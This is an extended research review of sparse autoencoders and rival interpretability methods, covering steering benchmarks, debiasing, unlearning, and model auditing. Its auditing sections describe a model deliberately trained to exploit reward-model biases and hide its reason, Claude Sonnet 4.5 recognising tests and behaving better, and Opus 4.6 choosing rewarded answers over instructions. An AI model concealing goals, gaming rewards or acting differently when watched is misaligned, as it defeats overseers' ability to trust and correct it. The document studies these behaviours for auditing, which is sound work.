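A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers.

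When Arad and colleagues dropped latents with low output scores, the steered text contained about twice as many tokens from the latents' lists. That result is partly built in, because the output score already measures whether a latent makes those tokens likely. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge rates the whole reply. On its concepts for Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
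|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement that made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their unfiltered scores were already much higher than the baseline for that comparison, and filtering raised them by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

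Arad and colleagues suggested that different requests or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. They had also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated the scores in a different order. Wu and colleagues computed the harmonic mean of the ratings for each reply, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test replies. For example, if one reply is rated 2, 0 and 2 and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both score zero under the original method, but their average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so the filtered SAE's apparent win over ReFT-r1 in layer 31 does not come from a fair comparison.

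The filter also removes concepts from the test, while the other methods' averages include every concept. If the latent for rental services has a low output score, it no longer counts against the average, but someone who wants to steer towards rental services still has no good latent. The gain over the unfiltered baseline is good evidence that the output score identifies latents that steer better, but it does not show that SAEs can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as supervised methods.

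An earlier result had also suggested that selection matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* returned to the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had studied, and greatly improved on their results with a low-compute rule for choosing which SAEs to use for editing.

### Whether readable latents steer better

If more readable SAEs also steered better, researchers could use auto-interp scores to choose SAEs for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested this by comparing SAEs' auto-interp scores with their steering scores on AxBench. It measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If the more readable SAE steers better in 65% of pairs and worse in 35%, the coefficient is 0.65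 − 0.35 = 0.3. The study varied the SAE design, the sparsity and the language model separately, so that their effects would not be mistaken for an effect of readability.

Auto-interp scores had some positive relationship with steering performance, which was clearest for JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. We would expect a loose relationship, because an auto-interp score doesn't measure what a latent does to the output.

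Ranking latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the top-ranked latents were not the best set for steering across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions were similar to a linear probe's tended to work about equally well, and the paper suggests including them in the selection.

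### Labels from Stack Exchange

The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026). It replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. The study used eleven forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and two layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each post, it measured the share of tokens on which each latent fired. It then used an F1 score, adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable, to find latents for which a high share predicted a particular tag, such as "baseball".

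They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001. From the remaining latent-tag pairs, they took the 50 best matches for each forum. They then steered the model with each latent on 20 requests and scored the replies with AxBench's ratings.

On several forums, the latents scored about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler to understand. On the concept rating alone, the gap between latents and prompting nearly closed. When the researchers steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, they got results close to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement does not come from a more lenient test.

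Better labels explained only part of the gain. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when the researchers scored both against their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that the score matters less when the labels are good. Using SAEs with more active latents made little difference, although the earlier study had linked sparsity to a closer relationship between readability and steering. Tuning the strength for each latent cannot explain the gain, because Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen thought this tuning helped, but they described AxBench as using one strength for all latents.

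The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and from different layers, and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting improved with the new tags, so LoRA might have improved too. The results also cover only the best 50 matches per forum, so they don't measure the chance of finding a latent for a concept someone needs. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure.

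They also found faults in the judge. When they steered with a latent labelled "spain", the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. Errors like these could lower the scores of steered models without changing the ranking of methods.

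Jørgensen and Hansen thought steering was mainly valuable in research, where researchers can use it to check a latent's label. They described it as "controlled damage" to the model and did not recommend it for everyday products. If a latent fires on posts about baseball and steering with it makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset. This check guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

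### What remains of the unsupervised advantage

In AxBench, the only SAE method that needed no labelled examples relied on automatic labels. It performed worse than difference-in-means, which needed examples costing less than a cent. The SAE version that came close to LoRA used thousands of posts that people had already tagged.

A researcher could also use those posts to find directions without an SAE. With 50 posts about baseball and many about other subjects, they can compute a difference-in-means direction immediately, or train ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen tested neither method on their tags, so it is unclear whether the SAE added anything the labels alone could not provide.

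The labels do play a smaller part in their method than in ordinary supervised training, because the SAE has already learned its directions and the labels are used only to choose one. The same dictionary can be used with many sets of labels, and quirks in the labels cannot have affected a direction learned without them, although they can still affect the choice of latent. The output score of Arad and colleagues is closer to the original promise, because it requires no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor. But it shows only that a latent has an effect, and someone still has to work out what the latent means.

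AxBench also did not test the situation where an SAE would have the clearest advantage, when nobody knows which concept to look for. A user can't write a prompt or collect examples for a concept they have not thought of. The benchmark gave every method a list of concepts taken from the labels on SAE latents.

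## Use in audits, debiasing and data analysis

Researchers have also used SAEs for jobs where they had no list of concepts or no suitable labelled examples, such as repairing a classifier that learned from misleading data, finding flaws in a dataset, or working out why a model misbehaves. SAEs succeeded at several of these jobs, but in most cases a simpler method later did about as well.

### Removing gender from a biography classifier

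Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using their professional biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The researchers wanted to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

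Their method, SHIFT, starts by measuring how much the classifier relies on each latent:

effect of latent i = L(x with h_i set to 0) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the classifier's loss on biography x. Switching off each latent in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects of all the latents at once from gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in each. They found 67 latents that mattered. A person looked at the text that activated each one and the words it made more likely, and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Some of these promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. The researchers set all 55 to zero and, in an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same misleading data.

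The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler method of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a classifier on what is left. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data, including for the group with the lowest accuracy of the four (male nurses are one such group). The last column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

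| Method | Profession | Worst group | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Classifier limited to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% | – |
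| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

SHIFT worked, and it beat the comparisons that Marks and colleagues had chosen. Deleting words worked just as well when the classifier was trained on layer 1 of the model. On layer 4, which the original study used, deletion reached only 86.5%, and someone without balanced data might not have known which layer to choose.

SHIFT seems to have depended largely on individual words. Ten of its 55 latents came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The post concludes that the task was too simple to be a good test of SHIFT, and that SHIFT might still be a good method. One advantage of SHIFT over deleting gendered words is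 that a person looking through the latents could discover that the classifier uses gender without already suspecting it.

The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. But, like Cunningham and colleagues, they counted coordinates of the residual stream as neurons.

### Suppressing knowledge about biological weapons

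Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model, or at least stopping the model from using it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with SAEs in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

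The first experiment used a single latent in Gemma 2B that fires on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, and a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Clamping it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with a probability above 99%, while its loss on ordinary web text barely rose. This worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices. Latents are never negative in normal use, so the clamp removes the concept and also pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

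This time Farrell and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, and they had to clamp 10 to 20 latents to make it unlearn a large share of the questions. They compared the results with RMU, a method that retrains the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. The two methods removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge, but the SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more, although it seemed to raise the loss on web text less. The researchers concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a great deal.

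Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, changed the way of intervening. The earlier method clamped a latent wherever it fired, even on a stray biology term in a harmless text. The new one first looks at the whole prompt x:

ρ(x) = (tokens on which any selected latent fires) / (all tokens in x)

It clamps the latents only if ρ(x) is above a threshold that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the latents would have to fire on more than ten tokens of a 50-token prompt. On questions the original model always got right, accuracy fell to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the earlier SAE method. All three methods kept accuracy on unrelated questions at about 99%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for clamping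 latents conditionally.

The first failure was therefore at least partly due to the intervention rather than the SAEs. But the improved method is largely a detector that turns the intervention on, and Muhamed and colleagues compared it only with the earlier SAE method and with methods that change the model's weights. A linear probe could also trigger the intervention, and probes had done better than latents at detecting harmful intent. Clamping also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection once someone can run the model without the SAE.

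### Flaws in datasets

In their study of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found SAEs more useful for inspecting the data than for classifying it. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They also pointed out that the SAE need not belong to the model under study, so a small model with a published SAE can be used to check a dataset before anyone trains a larger model on it.

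Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two of their 113 datasets. One consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that fires on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences in question looked ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. The other dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fires mainly on full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

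They then found both flaws again without an SAE. Most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that an ordinary linear probe marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. To see what the probe for ChatGPT text had learned, they interpreted it the way latents are usually interpreted, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most strongly. It responded most strongly to punctuation.

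The probes show that the SAE was unnecessary, but the researchers already knew what they would find. Someone who saw only the probe's top examples might not have recognised the flaw. SAEs also have practical advantages. Many published latents come with labels, and an SAE can reveal several flaws at once, whereas a probe gives a single direction that may mix them. On the wrongly labelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than the probe, which was trained on the faulty labels.

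### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025 Sam Marks and others reported an "auditing game", in which investigators try to discover what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret aim of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so. To succeed, investigators have to find the common cause of these behaviors, not just list them.

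SAEs at first seemed to be the leading tool for this task, but semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words, also worked well on the training data. In a later experiment, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

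### Two lessons from a strong baseline

Sam Marks, who worked on both SHIFT and the auditing game, argued that researchers can draw two lessons from such results. One is that the task was easier than it seemed, so success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability is needed less often than researchers thought, which makes the field less important.

The weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. Marks took the second lesson almost entirely from the auditing game, because its baseline, semantic search, does not look inside the model. When a linear probe reveals a flaw in a dataset, the baseline is arguably an interpretability method, so the credit belongs to another part of the field rather than to SAEs. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction.

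The word-deletion result made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but Marks still saw it as a method for cases where it may be impossible to collect data that separate a desirable behaviour from an undesirable one. For instance, a model that reports its own beliefs may give the same answers throughout training as one that tells people what they already believe. No list of words would separate the two, but a person might be able to identify and remove the relevant latents. Another researcher doubted that this problem would arise in practice, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could use that effort to create better data.

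### SAEs as a tool for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. SAEs lost on tasks such as detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept at the start. They did well on tasks where the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on a news headline, or what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The concept can be a familiar one, as long as the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

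Peng and colleagues also explain why we should expect SAEs to do worse than other methods when the concept is already known. Classifiers built on SAE latents do worse because the SAE loses information, and prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. SAEs are useful because they supply thousands of candidate concepts, which a researcher can search for those that predict an outcome. For example, one SAE trained on congressional speeches had latents for the national debt, tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of inaction by Congress, any of which might distinguish the parties. Peng and colleagues suggest similar searches for concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict patients' health.

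Several critics of SAEs have reached a similar view. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind the harmful-intent study, called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations. SAEs did worse than probes and simple steering vectors at detecting or changing a known concept. Another member of the team compared SAEs to clustering, which groups data in useful ways that need not match the true categories. This is a much more modest view of SAEs than the hope that latents are the units with which the model computes.

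Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were known, and it does not show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Semantic search and a probe's top examples also helped investigators find things they didn't know. The member of Nanda's team raised the same doubt, noting that some alternatives don't need access to a model's activations or an expensive SAE. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and a larger share to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. Peng and colleagues also do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and cite newer positive results on steering and on removing concepts.

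### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers now use interpretability to audit models before release. One problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. According to Nanda, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested.

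Nanda credits a very simple method with making the tests informative again. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between just two prompts, one in which the model was told it was being tested and one in which it was told it was talking to a real user, and steered the model away from that direction. The model then seemed less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the researchers could resume looking for misalignment. The calculation doesn't require an SAE, but someone must first suspect evaluation awareness, so it fits the pattern that Peng and colleagues describe, in which simple methods do better once the concept is known.

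### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which competes with SAEs as a tool for discovery and describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that tools such as SAEs have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because someone still has to interpret their output.

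The method appears in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team includes both Marks and the lead author of the study with 113 datasets. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation x and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error:

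‖x − R(V(x))‖²

Like an NLA, an SAE learns by rebuilding activations, but it has to use a fixed list of latents. The NLA's objective doesn't require its text to be readable or true. In early experiments the text sometimes turned into gibberish, so the researchers first trained the NLA's two models on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

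Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the auditing game. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. A run counted as a success if the agent established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. The researchers trained both the NLA and a competing SAE on general text, without the documents about the fictional study.

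Agents with an NLA sometimes found the cause without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help, with or without that access. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The website Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12–15% for agents with an NLA and under 3% for the baselines, so most attempts failed even with the better tool. These figures presumably exclude runs in which agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the study. Those agents often found the documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no additional advantage.

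The comparison also favoured the NLA because it started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but the test does not show how much of the difference comes from describing activations in words. The researchers also used a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have known to choose. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all.

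The researchers also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6, partly during its audit before release, and tested what the descriptions suggested.

| Behaviour | What the NLA suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in Russian to a prompt in English | The model had decided that the user's first language was Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies |
| Reporting 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model had already worked out the answer | SAE latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran |
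| Rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit" | The model had planned the rhyme | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and steering with the difference, changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Giving an even number when asked for an odd one | The model knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" produced more odd numbers |

The Russian case is the most convincing, because the descriptions led the researchers to suspect a specific fault in the training data, which they then found. The last case is the weakest, because the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. The evidence is independent of the NLA only in the first two cases, because in the last two the researchers made the steering directions by editing the NLA's descriptions and turning them back into activations with its reconstructor.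 Those tests still show that the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. The same team chose all four cases and did all the checking.

Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what a model believes. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of replies counted as aware, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its replies. According to Noqta, the rate was about 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The rate also fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test changed the rate in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the measure tracks awareness, but not that 26% is the true rate.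 On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly.

NLA descriptions also contain fabricated details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA produced a description that included a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training, so they trust broad themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. SAE latents are simpler functions of the activations and less prone to this kind of error. The team checked the NLA's descriptions against SAE latents, which generally supported them. SAEs also take far less compute to run. An NLA must generate hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

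## How researchers explain the field's rise and loss of confidence

Several researchers have publicly explained why the field put so much work into SAEs and why many people later turned to other methods. Their accounts are good evidence of what they believed and the reasons they gave for their own decisions, but weaker evidence about everyone else, most of whom left no account. Hindsight may also lead people who changed direction to exaggerate how mistaken the old one was, and people whose warnings were ignored to exaggerate how clear those warnings were.

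### Ten months of SAEs

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, says that enthusiasm for SAEs was greatest from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, when people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing. The first date is close to the launch of Golden Gate Claude, which Potts considers the moment when the field committed itself to SAEs. The second falls in the month when Smith and colleagues published their results on harmful intent. Potts often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach, and compares this to discussing carpentry with someone who thinks the word means hammers.

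On 5 August 2024 Potts wrote on Twitter that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me", since there was no record of successes to justify neglecting the alternatives. Potts accepts that a strong enough mathematical argument could have justified the investment before the experiments were done. But the argument for SAEs fell short, because a sparse SAE always loses some information, and even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would not single out one correct dictionary. Potts thinks a rational field would have spread its effort across several methods.

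The basic idea was not new either. In 2017 a method called SPINE used sparse autoencoders to make word vectors easier to interpret, building on course notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. The idea alone therefore cannot explain why interest surged in 2024.

Potts also claims that negative results carried little weight until influential insiders reported them, and that opinion then shifted abruptly. Part of the record supports this. In July, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* how badly SAEs degraded a model's predictions, and thought many people outside interpretability had not realised it. Another researcher agreed that the usual score produced "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Insiders were discussing serious faults in public eight months before Potts's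 period ends.

However, outsiders' results did influence at least one group of insiders. When Smith and colleagues explained why they gave SAE research lower priority, they cited AxBench, which was less than three months old. They also cited the negative unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, which their teammate Arthur Conmy had co-written. The new evidence and the insiders' change of mind came so close together that it is hard to tell which had more effect on the rest of the field.

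Potts has a stake in the dispute because he is the adviser of AxBench's two lead authors and a developer of causal methods that compete with SAEs. A simple causal test can check whether an activation stores the sum in brackets when a model processes "2 × (3 + 5) =". The researcher replaces that activation with the corresponding one from "3 × (2 + 1) =". If the model then outputs 6 instead of 16, the activation probably stores the sum. Distributed alignment search, which Potts helped develop, learns which directions in the activation to swap.

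Potts acknowledges that these methods also have weaknesses. They require carefully matched examples, and the most flexible ones can find apparent structure even in a random network. Potts also calls one complaint, about how easily Anthropic's ideas attract attention, "sour grapes". These admissions make the account more credible but not neutral.

### Expensive to train, free to use

Potts argues that the cost of SAEs weakens their main selling point, that researchers can use them to explore a model freely. If a concept is missing from an SAE's dictionary, the model may not represent it or the SAE may have failed to find it. To investigate which happened using SAEs, a researcher has to change the settings and train another one.

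Potts estimated the cost of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its developers had reported using more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations:

0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations

6.3 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 175,000 hours

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour per processor, the training would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. The estimate excludes the costs of running the language models and storing about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations. It may also be too low because the developers probably used slower, more precise arithmetic than Potts assumed.

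AxBench's labelled examples cost less than a cent per concept, so $210,000 would pay for examples of at least 21 million concepts. Somebody would have to think of all those concepts first, which an SAE is supposed to make unnecessary.

Google DeepMind had already paid for Gemma Scope, and anyone could use the results. Neuronpedia displayed the latents with labels and examples, so a newcomer could begin studying them without training anything or collecting data. This could explain why people with small budgets chose SAEs over cheaper methods, although the evidence is circumstantial. Measuring the effect would require surveys or a comparison with models that had no published SAEs.

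The free dictionaries also made it cheaper to criticise SAEs, so they may have helped spread doubt as well as enthusiasm. Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from Neuronpedia, and Kantamneni and colleagues used Google's published SAEs in their tests on 113 datasets. Potts says the AxBench team worked for just a few months on a "shoestring budget". Smith and colleagues observed that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, not all the latents that activate have a crisp explanation.

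Other methods may now benefit from the same convenience. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models.

### Short projects, informal publication and publicity

Kantamneni and Engels's two-week sprint on SAE probes is the clearest example of a short project that misled its researchers. They reported an advantage for SAEs, then withdrew much of the claim after building stronger baselines. This is only one case, and they corrected the mistake themselves.

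Potts describes a slower way researchers can mislead themselves. They begin with an idea of what an SAE should find, and if the SAE doesn't find it, they adjust the set-up and train again. The SAE still learns without labels, but the researchers' expectations influence which SAE they keep. Potts calls this an informal kind of supervised learning.

Stephen Casper suggested that peer review would normally catch problems such as the missing discussion of interpretability illusions in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but Anthropic did not submit its interpretability work for review. Anthropic has been open that some of its publications are preliminary. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. Still, a famous company's publications reach far more people than remarks at a lab meeting do.

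Informal publication also helped researchers correct mistakes. Smith and colleagues published their negative results in a post because they did not think the work suited a paper. They referred readers to a review by Sharkey and colleagues for more problems with SAEs, but that review did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until September 2025. People on different sides of the dispute contributed to the review, including Casper and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

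Casper complained mainly about publicity. Whenever Anthropic published interpretability research, the company and its employees promoted it in many posts, and the *New York Times* ran an article on the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared. Casper began to wonder whether the research was partly "safety washing", which makes a company look safer without making its models safer. Casper acknowledged that the article included useful criticism.

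A reader replied that striking results were important for building interest in the field. In defending them this way, the reader accepts that publicity drew people in, as Potts does about Golden Gate Claude. Neither Potts nor Casper shows how many researchers would have chosen SAEs without that publicity.

### The policy memo

Casper thought the publicity had also influenced politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a policy memo that advocates of AI safety rules often call models "black boxes", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used this claim to argue that open-source models could be trusted. Casper believed Anthropic's presentation of its research had contributed to the claim.

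Another reader objected that Anthropic had never said the problem was solved. Chris Olah had said in the *New York Times* article that many challenges remained, although "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The reader therefore blamed the venture capital firm. Another commenter thought the firm was lying to governments rather than repeating something Anthropic had led it to believe.

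Casper accepted these points as "basically fair" but suspected that broad claims, such as the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* about large models, had contributed to the misconception. That claim cannot have influenced the memo, because Casper was already criticising the memo on the day the paper came out. Anthropic's earlier announcements might have influenced it, but the main SAE results Anthropic had published by then came from a one-layer transformer.

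The episode shows that a false claim about interpretability had entered policy debate by May 2024, but it does not establish that SAE research was the cause, because the firm did not specify which advances it meant in the passage Casper's critics quoted.

### Exploration and benchmarks

Olah and Adam Jermyn, also of Anthropic, have defended research that does not aim at a benchmark. In their essay on qualitative research, they argue that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and should therefore be free to explore without fixed measures or settled conventions about what counts as a result. They worry that benchmarks would encourage people to refine existing ideas instead of trying new ones.

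Potts sympathises with this but is wary, partly because of experience in linguistics. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995, and linguists still joke that it has never gone from "program" to theory. Potts also thinks benchmarks help researchers who are not famous, because an unusual idea that scores well is likely to get a hearing. Without benchmarks, popular groups attract attention whatever they do, while others have to keep defending their assumptions. If a small university team could build AxBench in a few months, Potts argues, Anthropic could build a new benchmark every week and still leave its researchers free to explore.

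The history of SAEs gives some support to both sides. SAE researchers had standard measures and spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is the kind of narrow refinement that Olah and Jermyn feared. But researchers mostly lacked the evidence Potts wanted, a comparison with other methods on a task that mattered for its own sake.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course in March 2025

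Smith and colleagues called their own probing results "disheartening" but said these alone would not have changed their plans. They gave more weight to the overall pattern. Other teams had reported poor results on probing, unlearning and steering, and the few successes with clear comparisons mostly involved niche tasks or simple concepts. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs outperformed other methods. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

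Researchers also pointed to technical faults. Weak activations often had no clear meaning, latents failed to fire on some relevant text, and training produced distortions such as feature absorption, in which a general latent has hidden gaps because a more specific latent fires in its place.

The usual training objective favors absorption. Suppose a model represents a pig as m + p, where m and p are perpendicular unit vectors for "mammal" and "pig". An SAE with a latent for each direction sets both to 1 on every pig, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Another SAE could use (m + p)/√2 as the pig latent's direction. Setting that latent to √2 then contributes exactly m + p, so the mammal latent can stay at zero. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

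The second SAE has a lower loss and fewer active latents, so it looks better on both standard measures. Easy experiments can hide this fault but do not cause it, since a careful researcher who trained the same SAE would get the same result.

Some faults in SAEs may be fixable. Smith and colleagues welcomed the Matryoshka design because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to reduce absorption substantially. They recommended that researchers study the limitations of SAEs rather than pursue small gains in reconstruction, and suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute. They found it extremely hard to tell which faults were fundamental, so they lowered the priority of SAE research without ruling out a return to it.

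Potts thinks people overreacted to doubts from such insiders, as if they had learned that jigsaws are useful only for cutting curves and decided carpentry was useless. The DeepMind researchers themselves had said that SAEs were not useless and that they would keep using them.

### The simplest method first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a franker account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. New designs had lower reconstruction errors, but nobody knew how low an error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. The team had learned far more by trying SAEs on particular tasks.

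Google DeepMind also reported a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own team, towards "fancy", intellectually satisfying techniques. It now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, simple steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to try something more complicated only when those fail.

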